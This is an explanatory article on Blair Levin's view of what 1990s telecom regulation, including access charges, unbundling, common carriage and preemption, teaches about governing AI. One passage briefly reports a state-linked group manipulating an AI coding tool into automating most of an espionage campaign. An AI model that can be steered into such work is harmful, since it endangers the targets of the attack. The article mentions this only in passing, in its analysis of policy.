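# Blair Levin on what telecom regulation teaches about governing AI

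## Levin's career and the 1996 bargain

Blair Levin is an American telecommunications policy analyst and former government official. In the 1990s he was chief of staff to Reed Hundt, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that regulates telephone, cable, broadcasting and radio spectrum. He led the FCC team that carried out the Telecommunications Act of 1996 (the 1996 Act), which opened local telephone markets to competition. He later directed the National Broadband Plan, a 2010 federal strategy for high-speed internet access. Since 2023, and mostly in 2025 and 2026, Levin has drawn on both jobs to comment on how the United States should govern artificial intelligence, particularly whether federal law should override state AI laws and what sort of agency should oversee the technology. Telephone law is a natural place to look for precedents because Congress rewrote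 it in 1996 while the technology was changing and a handful of companies controlled the wires that everyone else needed.

### Forecaster and advocate

Levin started out as a lawyer in North Carolina, according to the National Urban League's short biography, *Blair Levin*. He served at the FCC from 1993 to 1997, then worked as a policy analyst for the equity research teams at Legg Mason and Stifel Nicolaus. He co-led a technology team in Barack Obama's presidential transition and returned to the FCC in 2009 to direct the broadband plan. Brookings' *Blair Levin CV* (2015) lists him at New Street Research, an investment research firm, from 2014. He is also respected outside his own political camp. In *Assessing the Rosenworcel Era*, written for the right-leaning American Enterprise Institute, Lyons (2024) called him one of the field's "most respected elder statesmen".

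Many published descriptions of Levin are now out of date. He announced in August 2026 that he was leaving New Street, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Telecom Policy Analyst Blair Levin Leaving New Street Research* (2026). In October he became a senior fellow at New York University's Center on Technology Policy, according to Neenan's *Levin Joins NYU Center on Technology Policy* (2026). He was a nonresident fellow at Brookings for years, but Brookings now describes that post in the past tense. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, lists him as a nonresident senior associate in its entry *Blair Levin*, which still places him at New Street.

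Levin's years on Wall Street matter for interpreting his views, because investors paid him to forecast what Congress, the courts and the FCC would do, whether or not he liked it. In *Telecom Then, AI Now*, a podcast from about March 2026 by the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which favours community-owned broadband, he said he has never let what he thinks should happen affect his view of what will. A competitor who sided with the party in power once predicted the opposite of what Levin did. Levin was right, and by his own rough estimate the competitor's clients lost about $60 billion to his in a day.

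When Levin told clients in August 2025 that the FCC could probably do little to block state AI laws, he was predicting how courts would treat the agency, not arguing that states ought to regulate AI. Communications Daily covered that note in *FCC Could Likely Do Little to Curb State Regulation of AI* (2025). He was also making a prediction in October 2026, in Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026), when he said that Democrats would refuse to pass a bill that broadly overrode state AI laws and that President Trump would be unlikely to sign one that left those laws standing. Levin expresses his own policy preferences mainly in interviews.

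### The bargain, step by step

For most of the twentieth century, AT&T provided the bulk of American local and long-distance telephone service as a regulated monopoly. As a common carrier, it had to serve anyone who requested service, on reasonable terms and without unjust discrimination. Common carriage rules give customers some protection against a monopolist, but they do not by themselves create competition. In 1982 the Department of Justice settled an antitrust case against AT&T through a consent decree, and in 1984 the company spun off its local operations as regional companies, known as the Baby Bells, each dominant in its own area. AT&T kept its long-distance business, where it faced competitors.

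The decree barred the Baby Bells from certain lines of business, including long distance. Nearly every long-distance call began and ended on a local wire, so a company that owned the wire and also sold long distance could have driven out its long-distance competitors. A 1956 decree had already imposed other restrictions. According to AEI's *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30* (2026), the record of an anniversary discussion, the 1996 Act undid forty years of antitrust limits.

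Levin gives his fullest account of what came next in *Beyond Preemption*, a conversation published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The Baby Bells began pressing Congress to lift the limits as soon as the breakup was over. Congress held hearings through the 1980s and early 1990s and almost passed a bill in 1994. It also objected that the decree had left much of the power over telephone competition with one federal judge, Harold Greene. The other guest, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, worked on the legislation. He traces the Act to a bill of about 1988 from Senator Bob Dole that would only have taken this power back. Over several sessions of Congress, the bill grew from a few pages to hundreds.

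President Clinton signed the final version on 8 February 1996. Its central bargain let the Baby Bells enter long distance and video. In return, they had to let long-distance carriers and other newcomers use the "last mile", the stretch of network that reaches the customer.

To provide that access, incumbents had to offer interconnection, the linking of two networks so that customers of one can call customers of the other. Without it, a new telephone company with a thousand subscribers would have little to sell, because they could only call each other. Incumbents also had to lease out parts of their networks at regulated rates and accept reciprocal charges for completing calls, as the Institute for Local Self-Reliance's *Thirty Years Later, the Telecom Act's Legacy Remains Unfinished* explains. Newcomers could then sell local service over leased lines until they had built their own. The main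 dispute was over how much they should pay for those lines.

The Act's backers did not trust the states to set the terms of entry for newcomers. Levin recalls that state utility commissions would have been friendly to the Baby Bells, which employed many people and had political influence in every state capital. Congress therefore gave the FCC authority over those terms and relied on preemption, the displacement of state or local law by federal law, to remove rules that kept newcomers out.

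Levin puts the 14-point checklist "at the core of it". A Baby Bell had to meet fourteen conditions before it could sell long-distance service to its own local customers. They included interconnection, leased access to local lines and switches, access to poles and ducts, and number portability, which lets customers keep their telephone numbers when they change company. Levin says all fourteen were controversial. The Baby Bells badly wanted to sell long distance but had good reason to delay opening local service to competitors, so the Act required them to open it first. Without that incentive, the FCC would have had only orders and penalties to make them open their networks.

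The Act also made schools, libraries and rural health care providers eligible for support under universal service, the policy of making communications available and affordable to everyone. The FCC set up E-Rate, a subsidy programme for schools and libraries that was at first capped at about $2.25 billion a year. E-Rate survived a court challenge from more than thirty telephone companies and state governments. Levin counts this extension to institutions among the most important parts of the Act.

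The Act was not deregulation in the ordinary sense, since it led to dozens of rulemakings, the formal proceedings in which an agency writes binding rules. Levin recalls 110, while the Institute for Local Self-Reliance puts the number the Act required at more than 80. The text was muddled, and Levin likes to quote Justice Antonin Scalia's description of it as "a model of ambiguity". A senator told Hundt that Congress had put in everything one side wanted and then everything the other side wanted. Where the wording was unclear, Levin's FCC read it in favour of the newcomers, because it most feared that the Baby Bells would dominate every market they entered.

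Thierer recalls that members of Congress divided over the bargain by industry as much as by party, so that one Republican might be a "Bell man" and another a long-distance man. Levin credits the bargain to leaders in both parties and to years of hearings in which companies tried to persuade people who disagreed with them. He and Hundt used to meet their critics at the Progress and Freedom Foundation, a conservative think tank. They seldom took its advice, he says, but it kept them from doing "things that were a lot stupider" than what they did. He doubts that anything like this process exists for AI.

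### One law among several

Levin prefers to treat the 1996 Act as part of a series of measures from 1992, 1993, 1996 and 1997, all meant to make communications "faster, better, cheaper" through competition. He calls the Act the central pillar of that series.

The 1992 Cable Act made cable companies sell the channels they owned to satellite broadcasters on equal terms. Satellite television grew, and the cable companies concluded that it would overtake them within about ten years, so they looked for another business and found broadband. Levin calls this one of the great accidents of policy, since nobody had designed the rule to produce an internet provider. The 1993 budget act let the FCC auction radio spectrum, which sped up competition in mobile telephony. Levin credits a 1997 World Trade Organization agreement with an internet that American companies dominated for years and with a productivity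 boom in the United States and abroad. That is a large claim for one trade agreement, and he offers no evidence for it beyond the sequence of events.

If the whole series produced the good results, no single clause of the 1996 Act explains them, and a lawmaker who copied only the Act's best-known provisions for AI might be copying the wrong part.

### An "A", with a reservation about timing

At a panel in January 2026, Levin graded the Act on its goals of competition, lower prices, innovation and wider universal service. "I give it an A in all of them," he said, according to Broadband Breakfast's *They Came Not to Bury, But to Praise the Telecom Act* (2026). He even saw the weak share prices of cable and telephone companies as a good sign, because competition had held them down while other technology companies invested in what ran over the networks.

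Others on the panel gave the Act lower grades. Randolph May of the Free State Foundation, a free-market think tank, gave it "a gentleman's C" because the FCC had made little use of its power to drop rules it no longer needed. Larry Irving, who ran the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency in the 1990s, graded it between a C-minus and a D on the digital divide, noting that the part of Queens where he grew up had no affordable broadband until the pandemic. Thierer (2026) told a House committee in *The Telecommunications Act of 1996* that the Act had not achieved what people hoped for at the time.

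Part of the disagreement is over which goals to judge the Act by. RealClearMarkets' *The Telecom Act of 1996 Needs a Deregulatory Overhaul* (2026) quotes the Act's preamble, which states that its purpose is to "promote competition and reduce regulation". May judges the Act by whether it reduced regulation, while Levin judges it by whether it promoted competition and does not include deregulation in his list of goals. Irving's complaint is harder to dismiss, because universal service is on Levin's list.

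It is also unclear how much the bargain itself contributed to the results. Levin says the 1996 Act "was really about voice", meaning telephone calls, and that it might have been better had Congress passed it four years earlier or later. The internet was just taking off when the Act passed, and the Act contained little about it. Only eleven years later, the Congressional Research Service similarly found that the Act had "barely contemplated" the environment that followed, according to the R Street Institute's *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30, Part 4*.

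The Act's central bargain did not last, either. Around 2004 the FCC stopped requiring the Baby Bells to share their networks on the original terms, and they went on to buy the large long-distance companies. Levin accepts that the hope of newcomers starting on the Baby Bells' lines and building out from there "collapsed". He leaves open whether policy failed or whether mobile phones, cable and the shift from voice to data had made the collapse inevitable. *Governing the AI transition* (2026), a Brookings commentary not by Levin, is blunter about the market as a whole, saying that "scale won" and that in key respects the old AT&T put itself back together.

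His "A" is easier to defend as a grade for the period than for the statute. Calls became nearly free and the internet grew enormously, but Levin himself gives much of the credit to cable broadband, spectrum policy and two decisions about what local telephone companies could charge. He also knows he is grading his own work. Asked in the a16z conversation what he would do differently, he joked that everything had been perfect, then settled on "mostly right".

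### What Levin has said about AI, and when

His comments on AI are scattered. The earliest substantial piece is a magazine article, *Who Is Going to Regulate AI?* (Levin and Downes, 2023), in which he and Downes advised business leaders to think less about how or when governments would regulate AI than about which government would do it first. Most of the rest are spoken comments, including a 35-minute podcast with the trade publication Light Reading, *The Divide* (Harvey, 2026), and an interview with the telecom news site Fierce Network, *'America used to build the future'*. Two of the dates below are estimates based on events the speakers mention.

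| Date | Source | Form | Main point on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Levin and Downes | Magazine article | Which government leads will shape how AI develops |
| August 2025 | Communications Daily | Report of an investor note | The FCC can probably do little to block state AI laws |
| About the end of 2025 | a16z | Recorded conversation | Protect children, deal with the power grid, create a digital regulator |
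| January 2026 | Broadband Breakfast | Panel | Help a sceptical public learn to use AI |
| About March 2026 | Institute for Local Self-Reliance | Podcast | The FCC should publish better data and plan for an economy that AI dominates |
| April 2026 | Harvey | Podcast | How the federal government should prepare for AI and future connectivity |
| 2026 | Fierce Network | Interview | The country needs an AI counterpart to the broadband plan |
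| October 2026 | Broadband Breakfast | Panel | Congress and the president will deadlock over preemption |

Levin does not seem to have written systematically about AI governance, and he does not claim to have a complete theory of it. He told the Institute for Local Self-Reliance that he had no unified view of what should be federal and what should be left to the states, and that his opinions had changed over time. In the a16z conversation, he said that Thierer had done far more recent work on AI policy than he had. His proposal for a "digital regulator", a federal agency to regulate digital technology, takes up a few sentences near the end of that conversation. He was answering a question from the head of AI policy at a firm that invests in AI companies, and he left the agency's powers and its relation to the states almost entirely unspecified.

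## Opening bottlenecks to new competitors

Levin gives the 1990s a high grade largely because of two decisions about what local telephone companies could charge. Both dealt with a bottleneck, a facility or input that rivals must use and that only one or very few firms control. He told a16z that history has "completely ignored" them and that they may have been the most important things his FCC did.

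Levin was speaking from memory, both there and in his podcast with the Institute for Local Self-Reliance. The best check on his account is a chapter by Reed Hundt, his old boss, in AEI's anniversary volume. But Hundt is also recalling his own work, so even where the two agree on a price or date, their agreement is weaker evidence than an FCC order would be.

### The price of finishing a call

A terminating access charge was the fee a local telephone company charged another carrier for completing a call to one of its own customers. Callers could choose among several long-distance or mobile companies, but the person they called usually had only one local company, so every carrier had to pay that company's price. Levin told the Institute for Local Self-Reliance that about 98 percent of voice calls ended on a landline at the time and that the fee was about 15 cents a minute.

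At 15 cents a minute, a mobile company paid local phone companies $75 a month for a customer who spent 500 minutes calling landlines, on top of what it paid for towers, its licence and staff. This made mobile service a luxury, and Levin recalls that his own phone cost his North Carolina law firm $1,200 a month. The FCC told the local companies to charge only their actual cost, which Levin puts at zero for one more call. Hundt remembers the new price as about a tenth of a cent a minute, which would have cut the charge for the same 500 minutes to 50 cents.

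The dispute was over what counted as "actual cost." A telephone network is very expensive to build, but an extra minute of use costs almost nothing, so the figure depends on whether the charge should recover a share of the construction cost. Levin says the FCC was "outgunned in some ways" but had two excellent economists, Michael Katz and then Joe Farrell, to argue its side.

He also says that AT&T's wireless company responded immediately with a much cheaper plan of 500 minutes, and that the mobile phone then became a mass-market product. In the AEI volume, Hundt gives a less simple account of cause and effect. He says the FCC set the low price some time after its first big spectrum auction, and he gives much of the credit to the new companies that the auction brought in. With five firms competing for customers, none could keep prices high. The low price and the new competitors came within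 a few years of each other, so the sequence alone cannot show how much each contributed. Hundt says that European governments protected their landline companies from low termination prices and that this slowed the growth of mobile networks there, but his chart compares the United States with the whole world, not with Europe.

### Keeping the meter off the internet

In the mid-1990s, most home internet users connected by dial-up, in which a modem called the internet provider over an ordinary phone line and stayed on the call. The FCC did not let local telephone companies charge internet providers by the minute for these calls. A charge of even one cent a minute would have cost a provider $18 a month for a customer who was online an hour a day, nearly as much as the $19.95 a month that America Online (AOL) charged when it began selling unlimited access in December 1996.

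Levin argues that a regulator can leave a new industry alone while restraining the older company whose wires it needs, so that a monopoly in one market does not become a monopoly in the next. "We didn't regulate it, but we regulated on behalf of it," he told the a16z podcast. He said the local companies wanted "to be paid for history, not for innovation".

Levin and Hundt give different accounts of the politics. Levin says the Baby Bells pressed members of Congress to require the charges. He says a campaign by Steve Case, who ran AOL, produced about 400,000 emails and gave the FCC political room to refuse, and he hints that the agency had something to do with the campaign. Hundt writes in the AEI volume that the Bells did not lobby against this decision, because they wanted to enter long distance and must have known that the FCC would keep them out if they slowed the internet. The two may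 be thinking of different moments. But the difference matters to a lawmaker who wants to repeat the success, because Levin credits public pressure with saving the rule and Hundt credits the 1996 bargain.

Hundt adds that landline companies also ended up paying internet providers. When two telephone companies exchanged calls, the one that sent more paid the other, and internet providers only received calls. The Bells had set the rate far above cost, so these payments subsidized the early internet.

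### Numbers, channels and airwaves

Number portability removed another obstacle by letting people keep their phone number when they changed mobile company. Levin says the FCC told Congress that people would not switch otherwise. Tom Wheeler, who then led the mobile industry's trade group and later chaired the FCC, lobbied against the rule as too complicated to work. He later told Levin it was the rule he felt worst about opposing.

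The program access rule opened cable channels to satellite television and, by accident, led cable companies into broadband. In the a16z conversation, Levin gives the example of John Malone, whose cable company TCI had stakes in channels such as CNN and BET and would not let them sell to satellite companies. Once the rule ended that, Malone could see that satellite companies had lower costs and more favourable regulation, and that cable needed another business. The telephone companies had developed DSL, which was faster than dial-up, in the 1980s, but they were making too much money from dial-up and second lines to use it for the internet.

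Hundt agrees that the 1992 Cable Act pushed cable towards broadband, but for a different reason. He says cable companies had to build more capacity to add channels, and that capacity later carried internet traffic. He also says, in the AEI volume, that using cable for the internet had not occurred to Malone. Whichever man is right, lawmakers who copied the rule could reasonably expect it to produce a second seller of television, but could not count on an unplanned benefit like broadband.

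Radio spectrum was a bottleneck that the government controlled. The FCC used to award many licences after comparative hearings. Levin says the favoured interests who won them often resold them, which caused a five-to-ten-year delay for the companies that would build networks. Hundt wanted to hold auctions quickly because it is easier to sign up people who have no mobile phone than to take customers from a competitor.

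Levin told the Institute for Local Self-Reliance that the FCC asked Michael Porter, a Harvard Business School expert on competition, how many carriers it should aim for. Porter expected the number to fall over time, so he advised starting with one more than the market seemed able to support. Levin says the agency then designed the auction that began in December 1994 "to have seven national carriers". Hundt instead describes a sale of licences for separate geographic markets, with room for five to seven winners in each and a cap on how much spectrum one firm could buy there. Eighteen bidders won 99 licences for $7 billion, and national carriers emerged later through mergers.

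Levin thinks today's three carriers are too few and that four would be better. When T-Mobile merged with Sprint, regulators tried to keep a fourth carrier by steering assets to the satellite company Dish. That plan failed, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Jonathan Nuechterlein and Howard Shelanski on the third edition of Digital Crossroads* (2026), a podcast with two telecom law scholars. Dish is now giving up much of its spectrum to SpaceX, which may become a serious competitor that the regulators had not planned for.

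### Unbundling and the case for leaving markets alone

Unbundling, the 1996 Act's own method for opening local telephone service to competition, did much worse. It required an incumbent to lease parts of its network to competitors at a rent set by regulators. Katz devised a formula for the rent called total element long-run incremental cost, or TELRIC. It estimates what an efficient company would spend to provide one element of the network, such as all the lines in an area, with new equipment. Regulators divide that amount by the number of lines to get a cost per line, then add a share of the company's common costs. If a line cost $1,200 to install years ago but an efficient company could install it today for $800, the rent would be based on the $800, and the incumbent might never recover the other $400.

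Companies fought over every assumption because so much money was at stake. In his chapter of the AEI volume, Thierer quotes a telecom lawyer who told The New York Times, "My children will go to college on this stuff." He also counts 1,575 pages and 6,770 footnotes in just three of the FCC's orders.

Mark Jamison, who directs a utility research centre at the University of Florida and edited the volume, blames the idea of managed competition itself. Newcomers that leased the incumbent's lines could offer little that was different, and litigation delayed their revenue, so many grew quickly and then disappeared. Jamison sees competition as a process of discovery in which companies experiment and customers choose, and he doubts a regulator can design the result in advance. Nuechterlein told the Technology Policy Institute that unbundling was very disruptive and accomplished little, because broadband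 and mobile overtook the market it was meant to open.

Levin concedes part of this, telling the Institute for Local Self-Reliance that he was not sure the FCC got the formula "entirely right". In the FCC's defence, he said that Congress had asked for leased access and that the policy might have succeeded if a later FCC chairman had not ended it.

Thierer criticises more than unbundling. He told a16z that where government left things alone, "we actually got the best results", and he counts the internet and, to some extent, mobile telephony as examples. Levin said he agreed, then brought up the two decisions on charges. Mobile and internet companies could set their own prices and experiment partly because the FCC had stopped the local telephone companies from collecting a per-minute charge.

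Levin does not seem to have answered Jamison directly, but the same reply applies, and Jamison's own chapter in the AEI volume supports it. Jamison reports that access charges made up about 45 percent of long-distance companies' costs and were several hundred percent above the incremental cost of the service. He also says the FCC unintentionally helped the World Wide Web grow by making carriers offer data services over open transmission facilities. John Mayo, a Georgetown economist, warns in the same volume that technology changed too fast for anyone to isolate the Act's effects, which should make both sides less confident.

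Some access rules clearly worked better than others. Shelanski singles out compulsory interconnection for wireless networks as one of the measures that mattered. It may have worked better than unbundling because newcomers had their own networks and needed the incumbent only to complete calls at a fair price, whereas unbundling had them rent the main thing they sold from the company they were competing with.

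### What carries over to AI

Levin applies very little of this to AI. In these interviews he talks about protecting children, powering data centres, cybersecurity, better public data and a digital regulator. He observes that every request to a data centre travels over a communications network, and he thinks a serious FCC would ask what that means for the networks. He does not propose common carriage for AI models. He comes closest to naming an AI bottleneck when he discusses the electricity grid, but his main concern there is that households blame AI for their higher bills.

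In the Brookings commentary on the 1996 Act and AI, Wheeler takes the bottleneck argument much further. He describes AI as a stack of four layers: chips, the cloud computing that runs on them, models and applications. A company that dominates one layer can use it to keep competitors out of another. Wheeler expects competition and open models to reduce the profits from models, leading developers to move into applications, much as AT&T entered local service when long distance became cheap. Once a company's AI is part of an office's daily work, the office will find it hard to switch. He therefore wants rules that guarantee fair access to computing power, models and distribution, within the limits of safety and national security. Audits, consumer protection and other oversight would build on that access.

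The case for compulsory access to models gets weaker if models are becoming a commodity, because their developers are then losing power over customers. The case is stronger for distribution, where a company can make its own assistant the default in software that people already use.

Lawrence, a Justice Department antitrust official, compared the two industries in early 2024 in *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?* He notes that telephone networks and large AI models are both very expensive to build but relatively cheap to open to one more user. Telephone history shows that such a market can support several competitors. Lawrence credits network upgrades to competition between companies with separate networks rather than to shared facilities, which supports the critics of unbundling. His main worry is that a company that controls one layer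 of an industry will use it to control another. Before its breakup, AT&T used its hold on local service to keep other companies out of the equipment market. The local Bell companies bought 92 percent of their equipment from AT&T's manufacturing arm in 1982 and 58 percent in 1986, after the breakup.

### Agents, user data and computing power

Interconnection was among the more successful telecom rules. Its closest AI counterpart would apply to agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks on other companies' websites. An agent booking a flight must reach the airline's site, much as a mobile call had to reach a landline. A platform with its own agent may want to block other agents or charge them for access, and Levin's principle would support preventing this.

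Lawrence cites as a precedent the FCC's 1968 *Carterfone* decision, which let customers attach other companies' equipment to AT&T's network. It led to a standard telephone jack, and inventors then produced the answering machine, the fax machine and the modem. An ordinary call requires very little from the network that receives it, but an AI agent may spend a customer's money or read private messages. A rule would therefore have to settle who the agent is acting for and who is liable for its mistakes, as well as the price of connection.

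Letting users move their data between AI assistants is comparable to number portability, which lets phone customers keep their numbers when they switch carriers. Wheeler, who once fought the number portability rule, now includes portability among the duties he wants for AI companies. A telephone number works the same way on every network. A history of conversations, files and preferences ties someone to an AI assistant, and a competing assistant might not make good use of that history. Still, letting people take their records with them seems a modest demand.

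Letting each user export their own history would do little about the advantage that worries Lawrence, who says a popular model can learn from its users, improve faster and attract still more of them. Forcing companies to share what they have learned from all their users might do more, but it would be far more intrusive. Nuechterlein told the Technology Policy Institute that the record of unbundling should make people wary of such mandates. Shelanski said he might be somewhat more optimistic about data sharing and interoperability.

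Requiring owners of chips and cloud computing to give competitors access would come closest to unbundling, and setting the price would be at least as difficult. Completing one more call cost a local telephone company almost nothing, so the FCC could set a price near zero without causing a shortage. But a chip doing one company's work cannot do another's at the same time, so a regulator would have to decide who waits, and a low regulated price would lengthen the queue. Lawrence suggests interoperability between cloud services, which would let AI developers move between providers without requiring a regulator to set the price.

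The spectrum auction is even less useful as a precedent. The FCC decided who could use the airwaves, so it could cap what each bidder bought before the industry existed. Private companies own the chips and data centres, and building an AI model requires no comparable public licence that the government could auction. Electricity is more promising, because states already regulate utilities. But Jamison warns in the AEI volume that utility rules assume slow, predictable growth in demand, and that regulators may apply outdated tools to data centres.

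### Common carriage for AI models

Ramzanali (2026), who directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy centre, makes the most direct proposal to apply common carriage principles to AI models. In *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*, given to a Senate subcommittee in July, he asks Congress to consider forbidding AI model providers to discriminate unreasonably in price, speed or quality among "similarly situated" customers. He traces the principle of nondiscrimination back to at least the Middle Ages. His first telecommunications example is Samuel Morse's telegraph company, which drew on Post Office practice when it promised in 1846 that "the first to come shall be first served". States and courts later applied the principle to the telephone.

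Levin's example is Windsurf, a coding application that ran partly on Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic cut back Windsurf's access in 2025 after press reports that OpenAI was about to buy the company. Anthropic also sold its own coding tool, which competed with Windsurf.

Ramzanali's rule might not have helped Windsurf. Anthropic could have argued that a company about to join a major competitor was not "similarly situated" to its other customers. The 1996 Act was tougher because it made the Baby Bells serve companies that wanted to take their customers. It also gave the Baby Bells a reason to cooperate, since they could not sell long-distance service in their home regions until they did. AI developers can already enter the markets they want, so Congress has no similar reward to offer them.

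The newcomers of 1996 also had few alternatives to the local telephone network, whereas companies that build on AI models have more choice. Windsurf used other developers' models as well as Anthropic's. A company can also download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer has published, and run it on rented computers. By Levin's reasoning, common carriage would make sense only for a model that competitors could not do without. A model might be that essential if, as Lawrence suggests, only a few were good enough for a particular type of application. Otherwise the case for regulating distribution and computing power is stronger.

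Safety is another difficulty. A telephone company carries other people's words, while an AI model produces content itself, and its developer sometimes has good reason to refuse a customer. Ramzanali describes a Chinese state-linked group that manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, into automating most of an espionage campaign against 30 targets. Any duty to serve would have to let the developer cut off a customer like that. Lawrence thinks competition and security can coexist, and notes that the three largest mobile carriers together handle thousands of requests a day from law enforcement. But that system relies on companies being able to see and stop what a customer is doing, which a developer cannot do once people run its open-weight model on their own machines.

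Telephone history also shows how a company can use safety as an excuse. In the 1950s AT&T tried to block the Hush-a-Phone, a plastic cup that snapped onto a telephone's mouthpiece for privacy. AT&T argued that only its own equipment would protect the system, and the FCC sided with it, as Thierer recounts in the AEI volume. A federal court then ruled that customers could attach equipment that did not harm the network. AT&T responded to later rulings by requiring protective couplers, which it made expensive and hard to obtain. An access rule for AI would need a similar test of harm, applied by someone other than the developer.

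## Federal law in place of state AI laws

In 1996 Congress overrode state laws that could have kept new telephone companies out of the market. AI companies and free-market analysts now want Congress to override state AI laws. Levin has two objections to treating the 1996 decision as a precedent, which concern what Congress puts in place of the state laws and who does the overriding.

### Sections 253 and 704

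Section 253 was the 1996 Act's broadest limit on state power. Under it, no state or local law may "prohibit or have the effect of prohibiting" any company from offering telecommunications service. The word "effect" extends the rule to laws that could keep a newcomer out without banning it, such as a ruinous city fee for laying cable. The FCC must preempt laws that break the rule. But states may still protect consumers, public safety, service quality and universal service if they treat competitors alike, and cities may manage their own streets.

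Section 704 did something similar for mobile phones. Congress wanted national wireless competition but let state and local governments decide where to put towers, provided they did not shut out wireless service altogether or discriminate unreasonably between carriers. Adam Thierer, who worked on the wireless language with Senate offices, told a16z that he used to favour such compromises but changed his mind because they led to years of disputes over towers, 5G antennas and municipal broadband. He thinks the delay helped the larger companies. He also remembers senators discussing a cruder compromise on satellite television, with a national rule for dishes up to about the size of a pizza and state rules for anything bigger.

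Levin's FCC expected to make some mistakes and preferred those that helped newcomers, so it often read unclear passages in ways that overrode the states.

The Supreme Court largely accepted this in *AT&T Corp. v. Iowa Utilities Board* (1999). State commissions and local telephone companies argued that the states, not the FCC, should decide how to price access to local networks. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the Court, called the Act "a model of ambiguity or indeed even self-contradiction", but held that the FCC could set the pricing method and leave the states to apply it. However, the Court threw out the FCC's list of network parts that incumbents had to lease, because the agency had not given enough weight to the Act's limits.

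Scalia added that Congress knows agencies will settle the ambiguities it leaves. The FCC could rely on that in 1999, but in 2024 the Supreme Court told courts to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. If the FCC tried to find power over AI in an ambiguous clause, it would have a harder time in court than Levin's FCC did.

### A ban on state rules with no federal rule

Levin first points out that in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, Congress decided how newcomers would get into local telephone service, then displaced the state laws that stood in the way. In 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, without a comparable set of federal rules. Levin described the position as Congress declining to speak and forbidding the states to speak either. It reminded him of a scene in *Duck Soup* in which Groucho Marx rejects an item as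 new business and then, moments later, as old business. If he is right about both episodes, the 1996 Act is a precedent for replacing state rules with federal ones, not for simply removing them.

Thierer replied that Congress "can absolutely do that" by declaring that it wants a field kept clear and building a "policy firewall" against new rules. Levin immediately agreed that Congress has this power. A good example is the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from imposing new taxes on internet access and did not create a federal tax. But in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot simply order states not to legislate. A preemption law has to regulate private parties, though it may do so by giving companies a federal right to operate free of certain state rules.

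Thierer argues that Congress should preempt state AI laws because states have more than a thousand AI bills and small companies cannot cope with so many sets of rules. He cites the 1990s as a precedent, when the Clinton administration treated the internet as a national and global market and the states, in his words, "weren't even in the car". He wants Congress to assert authority over "interstate algorithmic commerce", a term he admits is controversial, and to create a standing body to keep any remaining state rules consistent. He does not oppose all federal regulation, and has written about how it might handle AI safety and transparency.

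A count of bills exaggerates the burden, since most bills never become law. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, gave a better example of the burden at a December panel covered by Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do so. A company serving the whole country can face such conflicting requirements, and a larger legal department would not resolve the conflict.

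But the main reason for preemption in 1996 does not apply well to AI. Levin's FCC distrusted state commissions because they were friendly to the incumbents. States that regulate AI are mostly imposing duties on the leading developers, and the industry is asking the federal government for relief. Preemption might still help small AI companies, as Thierer says.

### A bill that has both halves

Levin made his first argument around the end of 2025, and the leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, now largely meets it. The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and the House sent it to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It would create federal duties for developers of the most capable AI models. Its preemption clause "matches preemption to the governance functions the Act occupies", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the lead Democratic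 sponsor.

The clause would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, protections for minors, rules for companies that use AI, and control over their own purchasing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Like the 1996 Act, the bill overrides states in one clause and returns power to them in others, so it could produce the same kind of litigation. A court would have to decide, for instance, whether a company that adapts someone else's model is a developer or a user.

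The June draft proposed preempting state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), whereas Section 253 had no expiry date. A time limit makes sense when nobody knows what rules AI will need, but it did not satisfy Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at the panel that Keith covered.

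Trahan has since taken a position closer to that of the states. On 19 November she proposed "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. That is easy to apply if the federal law allows fifteen days to report an incident and a state allows three, but much harder if a state requires a different kind of audit. Companies would also still face the varying state rules that Schruers wants to end.

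### What the FCC cannot do

Levin's second argument is that an agency's power to override state law comes from the power Congress gave it to regulate. If Congress never gave the FCC authority over AI, the FCC cannot displace a state AI law, however strongly it believes that AI should be free of regulation.

The idea comes from the fight over net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. In 2015 the FCC classified broadband as a telecommunications service, which gave it strong powers over providers. Under Ajit Pai, the agency reclassified broadband as a lightly regulated "information service" in an order that took effect in 2018. The order gave up most of the FCC's authority over broadband but also barred states from adopting their own net neutrality rules. Levin told a16z that the only authority the FCC was claiming over broadband was the authority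 to tell states they could not regulate it.

In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the reclassification but struck down the blanket ban on state rules. The FCC could still argue that a particular state law conflicted with a federal one. California then enforced its own net neutrality law, which another appeals court refused to block in 2022. The FCC had given up its power over broadband in order to deregulate it, and with that it lost the power to stop states from setting their own rules.

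Levin applied the same rule to AI in his note to investors. FCC Chairman Brendan Carr had cited sections 253 and 332, the second of which covers mobile services. According to Communications Daily, Levin answered that, as far as he and his colleagues could tell, no state AI law blocked a company from providing telecommunications service or dealt with mobile service. He also saw a political obstacle, because the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium.

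Carr claimed only that states might regulate "a portion of AI services" too heavily and that the FCC might help streamline those rules, according to Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws*. The article also cites a Congressional Research Service report, according to which the FCC's preemption power covers only services within its regulatory jurisdiction. This less partisan source supports Levin's argument.

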